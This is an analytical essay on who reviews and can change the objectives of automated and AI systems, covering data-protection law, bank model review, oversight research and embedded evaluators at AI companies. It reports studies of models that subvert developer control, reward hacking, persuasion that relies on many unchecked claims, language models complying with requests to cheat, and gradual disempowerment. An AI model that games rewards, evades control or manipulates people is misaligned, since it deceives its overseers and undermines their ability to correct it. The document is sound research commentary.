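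### Data protection and Canada's questionnaire

Data-protection law also regulates purposes, and it covers simple rule-based software as well as AI if the software uses personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Before any use that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate. A use is necessary, roughly, if no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and proportionate if the purpose matters enough to justify the intrusion.

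Suppose the clinic wants to analyse patients' voices to shorten calls. Voice analysis isn't necessary if the clinic could shorten calls equally well using only the length of past calls. Otherwise, a reviewer still has to decide whether saving three minutes a call justifies the intrusion, which means judging how much shorter calls matter, and that is part of the merit question. But under this test the reviewer mainly weighs the goal against what happens to people through their data. The goal itself causes 200 more patients per thousand to have to ring twice, and that harm doesn't fit easily into the comparison. The clinic would also write the assessment itself, wouldn't have to publish it, and would have to ask patients for their views only "where appropriate".

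Courts can apply a similar test with more force. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation challenged it, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it breached the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The challengers therefore stopped the system without having to show its purpose was wrong.

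Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closer to letting outsiders question a system's goal. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The department must explain why it wants to automate the decision, which needs the system will meet, and whether it considered alternatives without automation. Anyone can then read and dispute the answers. The directive also covers rule-based systems, so it would apply to a Canadian system like Robodebt.

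The score from these answers places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as peer review and a person who makes the final decision, but no system is forbidden because of its score. The directive also requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but this doesn't give anyone a right to challenge the department's reasons for automating.

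### Audits against a company's own rules

Lawmakers can also require outside audits, as Illinois does for AI developers in SB 315. What an audit can find depends on the standard the auditor uses. If she compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework, she is asking the fidelity question about a company instead of a system. She can report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but she would need a standard from outside the company to report that the test was the wrong one or that the model's objective was badly chosen. A developer that promised very little could therefore do well in an audit that checks only compliance.

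Such an audit still has some value for people who want to question the framework itself. If they can read the framework and trust that the company follows it, they can argue about its contents without first finding out what the company really does.

### Can oversight make a bad goal look acceptable?

Some critics think requiring human oversight can do harm by reassuring people who should be disputing a system's purpose. Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as recognising and overriding a bad prediction. In his view, the policies therefore help governments justify faulty or controversial systems, since officials can point to the person overseeing them.

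The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, accepts part of this criticism. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect responsibility. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

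Even so, the EDPS mostly recommends better review of outputs. It defines oversight as monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of those decisions. People could do all this conscientiously without asking whether the system should have been built.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They found that the same objections applied to all eight prominent examples they studied. One is that the system often predicts something other than what decision-makers care about, as Impact Pro did. Another is that an accurate prediction doesn't show which action would help. For example, a defendant who is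 likely to miss a court date may need a reminder rather than jail. Wang and colleagues argue that redesign can't easily remove these faults, so developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

A defender of these systems can answer that people who decide without an algorithm also make predictions, less openly and sometimes less well. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated the use of a risk algorithm for bail decisions in New York. They estimated that courts could jail up to 42% fewer defendants without increasing the number who fail to appear. Even half that reduction in practice would spare many people jail. But the estimate assumes that bail decisions should rest on a prediction of who will fail to appear, and Wang and colleagues want people to argue about that assumption.

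Oversight of outputs also catches errors that a review of objectives can't, because even a system with a well-chosen target will produce some wrong bills and miss some emergencies. Green doesn't propose to end this oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence for democratic review and approval before they adopt the system.

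Elected ministers backed Robodebt, so a democratic mandate doesn't guarantee a good objective. Public comment can also be powerless, as it was against Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, though Green's proposal would have given the critics a real chance of blocking it. His claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to test than his claim about what overseers can do, because testing it would require knowing how many systems governments would have abandoned if they hadn't been able to promise human oversight.

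### Who can see, object and compel

| | Who can see the goal | Who can object | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | Anyone can read the stated purpose; the rewards mostly stay private | Anyone can comment | The company |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can see what a system optimises for; the public sees much less | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator | Regulators and courts |
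| GDPR | People can learn why an organisation uses their data | The people concerned, or a group acting for them | Data-protection authorities and courts |
| Canada's directive | Anyone can read the department's published answers | People can challenge decisions about themselves | The department and the government |

The AI Act's strongest power over goals is in Article 82. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the regulator must order the company to remove the danger. That could mean changing what the system optimises for. Under the GDPR, an authority can ban a use of personal data.

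An individual has less power. Under the GDPR, she can sometimes object to the use of her data on grounds specific to her situation. Objecting may take her out of the system, but it doesn't change the goal for everyone else. The AI Act lets a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a system like Impact Pro came under that rule, a patient it passed over might learn that her score was too low, but probably not that the software's target was badly chosen.

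She could complain to a regulator, but she would have to guess what was wrong. The regulator could ask for the file that records the target, but it might have no reason to connect the file with her complaint. Unless it makes that connection, the people most likely to compare the target with the stated purpose are insiders, such as the staff banks employ to challenge their own models.

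## Which organisational arrangements keep the review of objectives meaningful?

The most promising arrangements assign people who didn't choose a target to question it, and give them enough power to get it changed. Hardly anyone has tested these arrangements on the aims of automated systems, so most of the evidence for them comes from other settings, such as banking and experiments on small groups.

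### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to reduce an AI system's risks, the person overseeing it needs causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). They had running systems in mind, but a version of each condition also applies to someone who reviews an objective.

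| Condition | Reviewing the clinic's calls | Reviewing the clinic's target |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can take over a call or stop the system | She can get the call-length target changed or dropped |
| Epistemic access | She can tell when a call is going wrong | She knows what the target is, what it is for and what it leaves out |
| Self-control | She can stay alert through hundreds of dull calls | She has time for the question, even in a busy week |
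| Fitting intentions | She wants callers to come to no harm | She wants the right target, even if the present one makes her look good |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A committee that can only recommend a new target to a manager who never replies also has a pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts as well. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness will struggle to do both if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker. The clinic's manager would face a similar conflict if she had chosen the target herself and her bonus depended on it.

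Requiring people to explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but according to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has to file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it. An organisation that wants people to question its targets should therefore ask for a written reason when it keeps a target as well as when it changes one.

Self-control and good intentions also depend on how the job is set up. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check how an AI system had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted clearer responsibilities and a chance to compare notes with other overseers. Someone who has just spent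 the day checking outputs at that pace is a poor choice to review the objective as well.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out for developers two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for a system and the people around it. Tracing, which Darapaneni and colleagues also cite, requires at least one person involved to understand the system morally as well as technically. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.

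A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason changed. If the clinic decided tomorrow that repeat calls matter, its phone system would carry on as before, because nothing connects that decision to the phone system's target.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasons close to an action from reasons further away. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Reviewers who check outputs mostly see whether the system responded to the close reasons.

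Baum and colleagues also take up the philosopher Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track the reasons that really apply to the person in charge, which may differ from the ones that motivate her. On this reading, tracking bears on the merit question. If a clinic manager cares only about costs, her job still gives her reasons to care about patients, so a system that served her wishes perfectly would fail the tracking condition. Somebody has to decide what her job requires, though, and they accept that careful people will disagree about it.

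### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long used models to make loans and measure risk. In guidance issued in 2011, two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge". They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

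The supervisors held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the model's developers and their pay rewards good criticism. They need enough technical skill to criticise the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, their standing in the bank and the backing of senior managers. These requirements match three of the four conditions fairly closely, but the supervisors said less about self-control, which in an office mostly means having time.

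In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model review group approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The new model roughly halved the measured risk. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, and the bank's own inquiry found that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and had approved the model despite problems with how it ran. The case shows that a bank can have a review group and still not get effective challenge, though one failure can't show how often such groups succeed.

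The guidance was based on supervisors' experience, not on trials. It dealt mainly with whether a model suited its intended use, which is closer to validation than to a full review of the objective. Such a check would still have been useful at the maker of Impact Pro, where a challenger with some standing could have disputed the cost target before the first sale. The guidance would have been less help to a challenger at a bank who wanted to question whether the bank should aim for fewer loans to poor people.

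### Who may change the goal

People who challenge an automated system need someone with the power to act on what they find. In the Robodebt case, tribunal members found the fault but could cancel only the debt they were reviewing. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight with different powers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, a system designer retrains the system after seeing its performance drift over many reports, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining because of what patients say. The designer and the compliance officer can get the system changed, but their job is to hold it to goals that someone else has set.

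Li and colleagues treat who has the authority to set and revise goals as a separate design question from what a check needs to know and who carries it out. They reserve that authority for the *principal*, the person or institution entitled to set the system's standard. An institution can't pass this responsibility to its software. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

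Separating approval from operation leaves the decision to people who know less about the work. The clinic could reduce this problem by letting anybody object to the target, requiring the manager to answer in writing, and having someone outside the phone project who is responsible for patients' care decide. That person would learn about the work from the receptionist and would have no target of her own to defend.

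A decision to change the goal also has to take effect in the running system. Baum and colleagues call this *modifiability*, and argue that review can't work if every revision requires full retraining, or if revisions take effect so late that reviewers are still inspecting behaviour from before the change.

### Recorded reasons and expiry dates

People can't easily dispute a target if nobody remembers why it exists. Baum and colleagues propose that anyone who delegates work to an agent should keep a *normative agenda*, a document they revise as they learn. It states the agent's purposes and their order of priority, what the agent may and may not do, which values should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to a person.

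One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader never wrote down that supervising students comes first, and may not have known how strongly she felt about it until she saw the pattern. She can then add this priority to the agenda, so that the next inspection can check the agent's decisions against it.

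This is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has shown in a trial that such agendas improve decisions. It also depends on records that people can read. Baum and colleagues point out that a million machine-readable justifications would not meet this requirement, even if all of them were correct.

The clinic could simply add an expiry date, so that its target lapses after a year unless somebody argues for keeping it. That person can use the recorded reasons to decide what to check. If the clinic had written "shorter calls will free the lines so that more patients get through", the next reviewer would have known to ask how many patients got through, and would have found the repeat calls. Renewal could still become automatic, especially if 40 targets expire in the same week. Staggered dates would help, as would a rule against renewing a target by copying last year's reasons.

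### A formula for checks and its limits

Li and colleagues give a formula for a narrower question of timing, which is how many steps an agent may take before someone checks that it is still on course. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, as long as all the steps before it were correct. Then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. The designer picks the lowest value she will accept for that probability, τ, and the longest stretch that meets it is

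*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

If *p* is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, the division gives 13.5, so the agent needs a check every 13 steps. If *p* is 0.99, it can go 68 steps between checks. But a τ of 0.5 is lax because it allows an even chance that something has gone wrong between checks. For 90% confidence, a designer must check the 99% reliable agent every 10 steps.

The formula assumes that steps have a fixed size, such as one round of editing and testing a program, and that each stretch starts from a correct state. Someone has to measure *p* in the actual deployment, and it must hold whatever the agent has done so far, though the steps don't have to be independent. Li and colleagues want separate checks before serious irreversible actions, however few steps the agent has taken.

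The result also depends on how good the checks are. For a task of 100 steps with a check every 13, they calculate that if each check catches and fixes at least 99% of the errors that reach it, the risk that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If each check catches and fixes only 90%, that limit rises to 33%.

This method schedules checks only on fidelity, because it counts a step as "correct" if it serves the goal the agent already has. Judged by call length, an agent that politely wears down the clinic's frequent callers gets every step right. The formula may even make the problem less likely to be noticed. With *p* at 0.999 and τ at 0.5, the agent can go 692 steps between checks, which reduces the work of checking fidelity but gives people fewer occasions to question the goal. Goals must therefore be reviewed on a separate schedule, with extra reviews when something relevant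 changes, such as the law or the kind of patient who calls.

### Where a goal decision is needed

Li and colleagues also sort tasks into five tiers by how easily people can verify the outputs, how long and irreversible the work is, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much someone must answer for the result. They place goal-setting in tier 4. The other entries in the last column follow from what they consider each tier's weak point.

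| Tier | Examples | Where a goal decision is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs or whether a program compiles | Before the work starts, when someone writes the specification |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommending content, screening for risk | When someone designs the audit and decides what counts as an error |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Agents on long tasks, self-driving cars | Before the task, and whenever the agent meets a choice that its goal doesn't settle |
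| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, product definition | In the task itself, where AI may advise but the principal decides |
| 5. Needing an accountable signature | Medical sign-off, court decisions | At the signature, if the signer may refuse because the goal is wrong |

One task can belong to several tiers. A coding agent's work may be in tier 1 when the question is whether the program compiles, and in tier 4 when nobody has decided what the program should do.

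Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are judgements, and the grade for disagreement about the goal is the easiest to get wrong. The clinic's manager would probably have treated shorter calls as a settled goal because nobody had objected, but the patients who had to ring back were not part of the discussion. With that grade, the phone line would never have reached tier 4. Someone other than the person who chose the target should do this grading.

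### Dissent that people mean

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a plan whether or not she believes the argument. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate tended to make better decisions than those that worked from an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

Genuine dissent seems to work better still. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups facing a genuine dissenter with groups facing an assigned devil's advocate. Genuine dissent led to more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe what she argued. A related study by the same group suggests this is partly because an assigned critic can prompt people to think up more support for what they already believed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey reported in 2002 that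 groups with real disagreement also looked for information more evenly, while an assigned critic had a weaker effect.

The experiments used short tasks, and the dissenters had no career at stake. In an organisation, someone who voices genuine dissent may miss a promotion, so there is less of it than there could be. If the results also hold in organisations, the best use of a manager's time is to find the people who already have doubts and make it safe for them to speak. At the clinic that would be the receptionist, and in the department that ran Robodebt it would have been the lawyers.

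A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to make people feel safe raising doubts. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A colleague wondering whether to raise a doubt can't tell which account is right any more than outsiders can, and may well keep quiet to be safe.

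### Practice without the system

People who do some of the work themselves keep encountering what a target leaves out. Suppose the clinic's receptionist answers the phone herself one morning a week and takes 60 calls. About 14 of them would be repeat calls, up from 5 or 6 before the new system. She would probably notice the increase, as long as callers mention that they have rung before.

The colonoscopy studies concerned skill at finding polyps, and nobody seems to have tested whether regular practice keeps people questioning a goal. The main reasons for regular practice are therefore that it requires few resources and that the clinic would learn other useful things from it.

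Sterz and colleagues describe evidence that seeing a system's output first pulls people's judgement towards it, and suggest letting people make up their own minds before they see it. Something similar may work in a meeting to review an objective. Reviewers could write down what the phone line ought to achieve before they see the chart of falling call times.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a company but are employed elsewhere might have an insider's knowledge and an outsider's freedom to question its objectives. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from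 retaliation.

Negotiations were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

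Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. These ties would make a bank supervisor worry about Faculty's incentives, even if its staff were honest.

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports and may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR's November assessment of the pace of research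 began in August, and Anthropic had kept a broader right to redact it, so later reports will show how much the new terms change in practice.

METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic when it concluded in May that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support the report's conclusion. But six people can't read everything, and Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up.

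OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether training encourages it.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
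- Goodfire is studying models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics replied that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

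The rule on approved employees matters most for dissent. A researcher who isn't on the approved list and thinks OpenAI is rewarding its models for the wrong thing can reach an assessor only with OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which limits how much the company can hide.

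Evaluators also have their own incentives. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research admitted that they had made some judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report partly because of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their findings, but an evaluator who depends on being invited back isn't fully independent, regardless of what the contract allows her to publish.

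The larger limitation for the review of objectives is what the evaluators are there to look for. Nearly all of their work at OpenAI addresses the fidelity question. Apollo comes closest to examining the specified objective, because it studies what the rewards in training encourage. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They also don't examine whether the company is training its models towards the right things. That may be reasonable for a first phase, since nobody has given METR or Apollo the authority to decide what OpenAI should aim for. They could still publish what they find about the company's targets so that other people can debate them.

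### Formality and blame

A review of objectives can become a yearly meeting at which tired people approve everything, or serve mainly to provide somebody to blame. Both have happened to reviews of outputs, and reviews of objectives have no special protection against either.

A committee that can't change a target may feel little responsibility for it, while its signatures make it look fully responsible to everyone else. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than overseers who had one. Other people may still blame them. Li and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes a disproportionate share of the blame for a system she barely controlled.

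The best protection is to have the people who can change a target sign for it. If only the clinic's board can drop the target, the board should sign the renewal, and the reviewers should sign only their advice. Baum and colleagues add that the person in charge should be *answerable*, meaning that she owes others an explanation of her reasons for the agenda even when nothing was her fault. This is easier to accept than blame, and people who expect a fair hearing are probably more willing to admit that a target was wrong.

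An organisation can also look for signs that its reviews have become a formality.

| Sign | What would be worrying | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives changed or withdrawn after review | None for several years | The objectives may have been good |
| Where objections come from | Only from people assigned to object | Staff may have had no complaints |
| Time from an objection to a reasoned answer | Months, or no answer at all | Quick answers can be empty |
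| Evidence the reviewers used | Only the system's own figures | Outside data may not exist |
| Whether changes reached the running system | New wording, same behaviour | Some effects take time to appear |

The first sign becomes informative only after a few years. Suppose an organisation reviews 40 objectives a year and each has a 5% chance of being bad enough to change. Even perfect reviewers would change none of them in about 13% of years (0.95 to the power of 40). Three such years in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, if each year's faults are independent. After three years without a change, either the objectives are unusually good or the reviewers aren't examining them closely.

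If managers make the number of changes a target, reviewers could meet it by rewording harmless objectives. A better test is to slip in an invented objective with a known flaw, much as researchers plant a hidden aim in a model for an auditing game. The clinic could ask its reviewers to approve a proposal to reward the phone system for fewer complaints, which the system could most easily achieve by making it harder to complain. If they approve it without a question, the clinic learns that its reviews can miss such flaws before any patient is affected.

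## If AI systems judge objectives better than people, should people still decide?

People can have good reasons to keep the decision even when an AI system judges goals better than they do. Competence at judging a goal doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to set it, because authority depends on whose goal it is. A doctor may know far better than her patient which treatment will add the most years to his life, but he still has the right to refuse it.

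Judging objectives well takes several abilities. Suppose the clinic's board consults an AI adviser that has read the phone log and the hospital's records. The adviser reports that the call-length target leaves out repeat calls, which the board can check. It then recommends that everyone wait a little longer so that a few very ill patients can have longer calls. The board can check how long the waits would be, but no record shows whether the trade-off is fair. The adviser might still be good at judging fairness in one sense, if it could predict what the board and the patients would agree on after a long discussion. Anthropic's comparison of its models' research judgement with its staff's is not evidence of that ability, because people had already chosen the problems.

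### Arguments for keeping the decision with people

Li and colleagues reserve the authority to set and revise goals for people and institutions, even when machines do the checking. They argue that a machine can supply information about what somebody already intends, but changing the goal requires authority that only an institution's rules can give. An accountant may draft a better budget than the town council could, but the council must still vote to adopt it.

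Li and colleagues make this claim only about AI systems that serve human purposes, so it is nearly true by definition. It also doesn't settle how much a board may delegate to an AI system, because they let a system *apply* a standard on people's behalf. If the standard is "help our patients", choosing between shorter calls and fewer repeat calls could count as applying it. The board would then formally keep its authority, but the AI would make every choice that patients notice.

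Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, try to say which choices people should keep in scientific research. Their test has two parts:

- **Human understanding.** Researchers may delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people keep the judgements about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

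The test is meant to hold even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers. Under its second part, public institutions and the communities that research affects decide its goals and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses and methods. Because nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI had ranked first, Heidari and Mohseni ask that a named person be accountable for each question, give reasons for it, and have real power to reject what the AI proposes.

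They also ask why an AI that understood human values perfectly shouldn't choose the questions. They answer that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. People also work out what they value partly by arguing about it, so relying on a correct forecast would skip the process that makes the choice theirs.

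The analogy is most convincing where people actually deliberate, but at the clinic a manager chose call length as the objective without asking any patients. Heidari and Mohseni accept that science often falls short in the same way, and conclude that people should deliberate more widely. That seems right, but until they do, the choice may be between an AI's forecast of what patients want and a manager's guess. Neither has much democratic authority, although the board can dismiss the manager.

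These advocates of human direction concede that it has other drawbacks. People can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, and communities can't deliberate about everything, so they would let AI make many routine choices. They would also let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as long as the scientific record labels it "verified" and not yet "understood". The requirement to understand discoveries still has a cost, because money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding the next one.

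*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for people to keep deciding that doesn't depend on their right to decide. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government needs workers who pay taxes, officials who apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers who could refuse an order. If AI takes over this work, the government can keep running whether or not people approve of its aims.

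Their present-day example is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue, so it depends less on its citizens and can become less responsive to them. They think elections might continue in a state run largely by AI. Politicians would still nominally decide, but they would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents often refused to cheat for an employer while language models mostly complied, which shows the same loss on a small scale. The larger claim is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Rentier states also differ. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's existing institutions probably matter a good deal. The argument also concerns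 wholesale replacement, so it gives little reason to worry about an AI that picks one clinic's phone target. The concern is much stronger if AI picks the targets for every clinic, does the work and produces most of the tax revenue.

### Arguments for giving AI a larger part

People often set poor goals, even when setting goals is their job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes cases of reward hacking and reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. It advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

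Interested parties can also shape people's goals to suit themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence policy and culture. An AI critic has an advantage over the clinic's manager because it has no bonus that depends on call length. But the company that trained it has its own interests, and if thousands of organisations use the same critic, it could spread that company's bias to all of them.

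Some evidence suggests that AI can help people question a specified objective. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise a score the user has defined. An AI assistant turned each mathematician's description of a problem into a starting program and a scoring function. Before the mathematician started a run that might last days, a second agent looked for known forms of reward hacking, such as a program getting a falsely high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

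The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that users typically can't fully describe their objective at the start, and work out what they want by running experiments and seeing what goes wrong, a process they call *intentmaking*. Here the system prompted people to revise their objectives repeatedly. But the study was qualitative and had no control group, so it can't separate the critic's contribution from what people learned from failed runs. The critic checked whether a score captured the problem, but had no part in deciding whether the problem was worth solving.

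Other evidence suggests that AI help could make people question less. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This is a correlation between self-reports, and people may trust AI more on tasks that need less thought. An experiment could give half of a group of managers an AI critic and ask everyone to review a target with a planted flaw, then have everyone review a second flawed target without the critic. If those who had used the critic did better than the others on the first target but worse on the second, the critic would have helped them while making them dependent on it.

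A human veto might also add little. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Suppose the clinic's adviser proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are good. If the board blocks 30% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, it stops 3 bad targets and 9 good ones. The veto is then worth having only if adopting a bad target does more than three times as much harm as blocking a good one. It may well do so, since the adviser can propose a good target again. But the calculation depends on someone's standard for a good target, and if the board and the patients disagree about that standard, they will also disagree about whether 90 of the targets were good.

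### When AI advises and people decide

One compromise is to let AI do the analysis and people make the decision. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should hold authority over consequential decisions, so people seem able to want AI to do much of the work without giving up that authority. But the compromise achieves little if the AI's advice effectively determines what people decide.

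In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI can shift people's opinions when someone instructs it to. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

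AI's advantage also appeared when money was involved. People who talked to AI gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, compared with 6.6 pence more for people who talked to professional fundraisers.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

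The AI was instructed to persuade, so none of this tests neutral advice, and the participants weren't responsible for any real policy. Good advice should also change people's minds. But it is worrying that people were moved by the quantity of claims and couldn't tell which ones were false. A board that feels well informed after talking to its adviser therefore can't treat that feeling as evidence that the adviser is right. A board member might even follow advice she doubts, because in McLaughlin and Spiess's model a mistake is worse for her if she made it against a recommendation.

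Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for decisions than for opinions, because a target the clinic's board adopts on the afternoon of the conversation stays in force after the members' enthusiasm has faded.

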